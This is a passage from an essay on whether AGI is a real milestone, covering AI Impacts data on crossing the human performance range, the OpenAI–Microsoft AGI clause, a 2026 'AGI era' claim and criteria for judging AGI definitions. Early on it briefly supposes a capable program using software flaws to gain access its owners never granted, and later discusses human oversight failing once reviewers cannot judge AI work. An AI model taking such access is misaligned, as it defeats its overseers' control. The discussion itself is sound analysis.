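Consequences can be large even when they are slow. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, decades before most American homes had electricity, and historians reasonably call it a milestone. Very few inventions would count as milestones if their effects had to be immediate.

The third premise is right that a capable machine can do little without access to anything, but some capabilities can let a machine gain access that nobody granted. A program good enough at finding flaws in software might get into systems its owners meant to keep it out of. Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial incentives and regulation to keep AI under human oversight. That may happen, but it depends on what thousands of companies choose to do and on whether the people overseeing AI can still judge what it is doing.

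Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion was false for at least one company when they published it in May 2025. Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI had been declared. Apart from this unusual case, events have mostly supported them. They accepted that they might be wrong about AI improving itself, and recommended early warning systems for it. Anthropic gave roughly this kind of warning in November 2026, when it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The announcement concerns one specific danger, and Anthropic didn't have to decide whether Claude was AGI to make it.

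### Whether the human range is narrow or wide

Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Early AGI researchers expected machines to go past it, since there is no reason to think that people are as intelligent as anything can be. If Goertzel is right, reaching the human level should not by itself make a steadily improving machine slow down or speed up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, went further in Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, arguing that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because their brains have the same parts. We usually put the two at opposite ends of a scale, but he draws a much longer line on which they almost touch, with a chimpanzee and a mouse further down. Nick Bostrom used the same picture in a 2015 talk, saying "The train doesn't stop at Humanville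 Station" (Amara's transcript, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*), to argue that machines would go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's almost at once.

The research group AI Impacts checked this against history by asking how long machines took to go from the level of a weak human to that of the best.

| Task | Weak human level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
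| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | 1956–1961 | 1994 | 33–38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | About 2019 | About 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best human's, instead of the year of Deep Blue's victory. The early ratings come from weak sources. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) also relies partly on informed guesses about the first programs. The dates for English draughts and StarCraft come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), but the StarCraft figure covers progress only up to a high professional level.

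The chess ratings also show no sign of a jump or a pause as programs passed the world champion. Programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year. The best program had reached 3558 by 2020, a rise of 47 points a year. The comparison is rough because different organisations produced these ratings. Chess passes the first test, since ratings let people recognise the crossing, but seems to fail the second.

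Image recognition looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. Machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and then only three to match a trained one. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its untrained level on five people (the researchers and some friends) and its trained level on one careful annotator, so the full human range may be wider.

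Slate Star Codex's post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) offers a possible explanation for both patterns. It gives the example of a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, but it does only a couple of sums a second, however fast the computer is. A person playing chess might be in the same position, using a brain that evolved for something else. Beginners would then play almost as badly as possible, and other players could be far better. By contrast, nearly everyone is good at recognising objects, because that is what much of the brain is for.

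Slate Star Codex points out a problem with this explanation. Driving also depends on seeing and moving, yet by 2017 self-driving cars had for some time remained better than the worst human drivers but worse than the best.

Similar brains can perform differently, just as one loose wire can stop a car that is otherwise identical to a working one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that new harmful mutations appear in every generation, so we should expect large differences between people whether or not brains are easy to improve. It also cites a university mathematics competition in which a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

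The human range could even be wider than everything below it. Slate Star Codex imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an unintelligent person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine starting from zero and gaining four points a year would match the chimpanzee after five years but take another 45 to match Einstein, most of them within the human range. This would give us plenty of warning. On the other hand, if evolution got from 20 to 200 fairly quickly, intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design works.

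Recent progress in mathematics was much faster than progress in chess. GPT-4, released in 2023, earned less than half the points for mathematics when Hendrycks and colleagues later tested it, and by 2026 AI models were solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. AI is improving more slowly at paid freelance work. Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, though he says it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, which would be about five years.

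Both sides of this dispute place minds on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that predictions of exponentially growing intelligence need such a scale too, because otherwise there is no single quantity to grow. If a machine's abilities are uneven, it enters and leaves the human range at a different time for each one. The width of the human range still matters for each ability. As *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains, it affects how long we have between AI useful enough to change the economy and AI capable enough to be extremely dangerous.

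### Why the human level might still matter

A robot slightly taller than two metres will have trouble with our doors, even though nothing in physics makes that height special. Human-level performance could matter in the same way, because people have built so much around human abilities.

Wages are one example. An employer who pays £20 for a piece of work has no use for a machine that does it equally well for £21. At £19 the machine is cheaper, so a small drop in cost might lead the employer to replace a whole department. But other employers pay £12 or £40 for similar work, so across an economy the change would be spread over many prices and probably many years.

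A sharper change could come when machines can do every part of a job. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and a machine can do some of them instantly. With five steps automated, the project takes five hours, half as long as before. With nine automated, it takes one hour, a tenth as long. Once the machine does the tenth step too, human speed no longer limits the project, though it might still have to wait for a delivery or a clinical trial. This is a good reason to think that matching people at everything would matter more than matching them at nearly everything, and it is the most serious challenge to the claim that no threshold is special.

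Human oversight also has a limit near the human level. A reviewer who is worse than the machine may spoil more answers than they correct. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on oversight to keep capable machines under control, so by their reasoning it should matter when reviewers can no longer tell good work from bad. This will happen at different times in different jobs. A company can also control a machine without understanding its work, such as by limiting what it can access, but it needs to know when it has to depend on such methods.

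Tests and training data are the third example. People write the questions and usually the answers, so a machine gets harder to measure once it is better than they are. Language models also learn first from human writing, which might carry them quickly to roughly the human level. Developers would then need another source of improvement, such as problems with answers that a program can check. If so, the human level marks the limit of one training method, and progress could continue with others.

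These reasons support many small thresholds, one for each kind of work or oversight, more than they support a single threshold called AGI.

### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Information Age reported that Greg Brockman said at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that in a couple of years people might decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. He was more direct in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

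ARC Prize, whose test had produced Astra's most striking result, called the model meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition of AGI was stable enough to support such a claim. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

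The AGI Society tried to supply the evidence that Brockman and Huang had left out. It noted that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, then listed many that researchers have proposed. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. The list also includes ten very different tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set in advance, with success on at least eight counting as strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these tasks in his reply to Huang.

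Astra's release does badly on the first of the four tests. People who had seen the same results disagreed about whether anything had crossed the threshold, and Brockman himself expected the date to become clear only later.

It does better on the second, but only in part, because the improvement looks sharp in some abilities and ordinary in others. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose about eightfold between July and September. Its score on Agents' Last Exam rose by less than six points, and Astra is level with a rival from Anthropic on freelance projects.

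Astra can do useful things that earlier models couldn't, and it would have done them whatever it was called. Announcing it as "AGI" seems to make little difference, except perhaps to investors' confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI companies would have strong incentives to declare some system AGI, because they had promised it and part of their value might depend on that promise.

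It is also hard to say who should have acted differently because of the label. A law firm deciding whether to use Astra would learn more from trying it on fifty old contracts than from Brockman's opinion. Someone worried about cyberattacks would want to know how well it breaks into computers, and the label added nothing to the detailed results on that.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract

The label "AGI" could once have been worth billions of dollars. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this clause through the companies' public statements.

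OpenAI's charter definition was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had used a different one, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test would be easier to apply than "most economically valuable work", though accountants would still have to estimate what a system could earn before it had earned it. The test also has little to do with intelligence, since a very popular video game could in principle meet it, and a system that could prove theorems would fail if it couldn't make enough money.

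In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and this process were unchanged.

OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison reasonably takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

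OpenAI and Microsoft had made AGI a milestone by agreement, as legislators did with the age of 18. It had large consequences and gave both sides a reason to act, but it lacked a line that both could recognise. They also had opposite interests in where that line fell, since an early declaration would help OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. The years 2030 and 2032 aren't connected with any change in AI, but both companies can tell when they arrive without a panel of experts. The companies haven't said publicly that this was the reason for the change.

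Brockman could say "we're there" in September without putting the licence in doubt because the amendment had changed the terms four months earlier. Under the old terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether he was making a declaration.

### Moving the goalposts

When a machine does something critics said it couldn't, they sometimes respond that the task never required intelligence. Supporters of AI often complain that this is moving the goalposts. It can be, but raising the standard can also be a sensible response to new information.

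Suppose two people said in 2015 that a machine would have to be intelligent to win at Go. After AlphaGo's victory, the first says that Go is just calculation. But the rules of Go hadn't changed since 2015, so unless this person has learned something about how the program wins, the only new fact is that they were wrong. The second waits until researchers find that an amateur can beat the best programs with a simple trick. That finding is new evidence about the test, and the second person concludes from it that winning shows less understanding than they had thought.

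Whether raising the bar is justified depends mostly on the reason for it. Someone who raises it should be able to name something the old test was supposed to show but didn't. SQuAD, for example, was meant to test reading, but a program could pass it by copying words from the passage. They should also admit that the machine did what they had asked, and say in advance what would satisfy them next, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks. The new standard should be one the critic would accept for people. No person would count as generally intelligent if that required being outstanding at everything.

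Companies can also change the threshold, usually by lowering it. Musser observes that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after each advance to keep machines on the other side, whereas AI companies now try to erase it. In September Brockman stressed how fast Astra could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, which is impressive but falls well short of the standard for AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Critics who say that this isn't AGI are still applying that standard.

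The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a more charitable explanation for the argument, which is that people naturally disagree more about a destination as they get close to it. People driving from Edinburgh to London can agree for hours that London is to the south. Near the city, one says they have arrived when they cross the ring road, another when they see the Thames, and a third when they reach the hotel. If anything, their disagreement suggests that they are near London, rather than showing that they are lost or that London is imaginary.

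AGI can be a meaningful term even if people disagree about whether it has arrived, but that doesn't make it a milestone. If the boundary is wide, there is no single moment of arrival, and people who need to act at a particular point would do better to choose a more specific threshold. Some of the disagreement also began long before anyone was close to AGI. Researchers had collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence about two decades ago, and a person who cares about learning efficiency and one who cares about paid work may have had different goals in mind all along.

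### How to judge a claim of AGI

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a way to assess definitions of AGI before anyone applies them to a machine. It rates each definition high, partial or low on the first five criteria below and gives a written description for the sixth.

| Criterion | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Testability | Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed? |
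| Generality | Does the definition require breadth, over areas that nobody can change after seeing the results? |
| Autonomy | Does it say whether the system must set its own goals? |
| Reference standard | Which people, or what other standard, must the system match? |
| Stability | Does the same rule give comparable results over time? |
| Governance | Who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can challenge it and who can change it? |

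A definition can do well on the autonomy criterion with any answer, as long as it gives one. There is no total score, because a total would hide the differences the criteria are meant to show.

OpenAI's charter definition gets a "partial" on all five rated criteria. DeepMind's levels do well on generality and autonomy but don't specify the tests. The ten-area test by Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet's definition both rate high on testability, generality and reference standard. None of the definitions rates high on stability. ARC Prize, for example, made its test harder in a fair way, announcing and explaining the move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, but scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

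Aguilera Briones then tests a typical claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold if performance on a chosen set of tasks is enough. It fails on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses the same well-educated adult but requires AI to match that adult in every area, including memory. On OpenAI's definition, the answer is unclear without evidence about jobs. Whether the same system counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition, which the claim leaves out.

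The claim also failed on Chollet's definition, because the best entry in the 2025 ARC contest solved only 24% of the puzzles. Astra's results have since removed this objection. Clear definitions are useful partly because they let everyone see which objections a new result removes and which remain.

The ratings are less certain than they look in the table. One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The governance criterion is also easy to misuse. OpenAI and NVIDIA stand to gain if people believe that AGI has arrived, which is a reason to want outside checks but not evidence that either company is wrong.

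Huang's statement can't be rated, because it came with no definition and so no result could have shown it to be false. A checkable claim would be longer and less exciting. OpenAI might say, for instance, that Astra does at least as well as the median adult on all ten of DeepMind's faculties, using secret tasks that an outside group sets and marks. If Astra then scored below the median adult on memory, the result would show that the claim was wrong and by how much.
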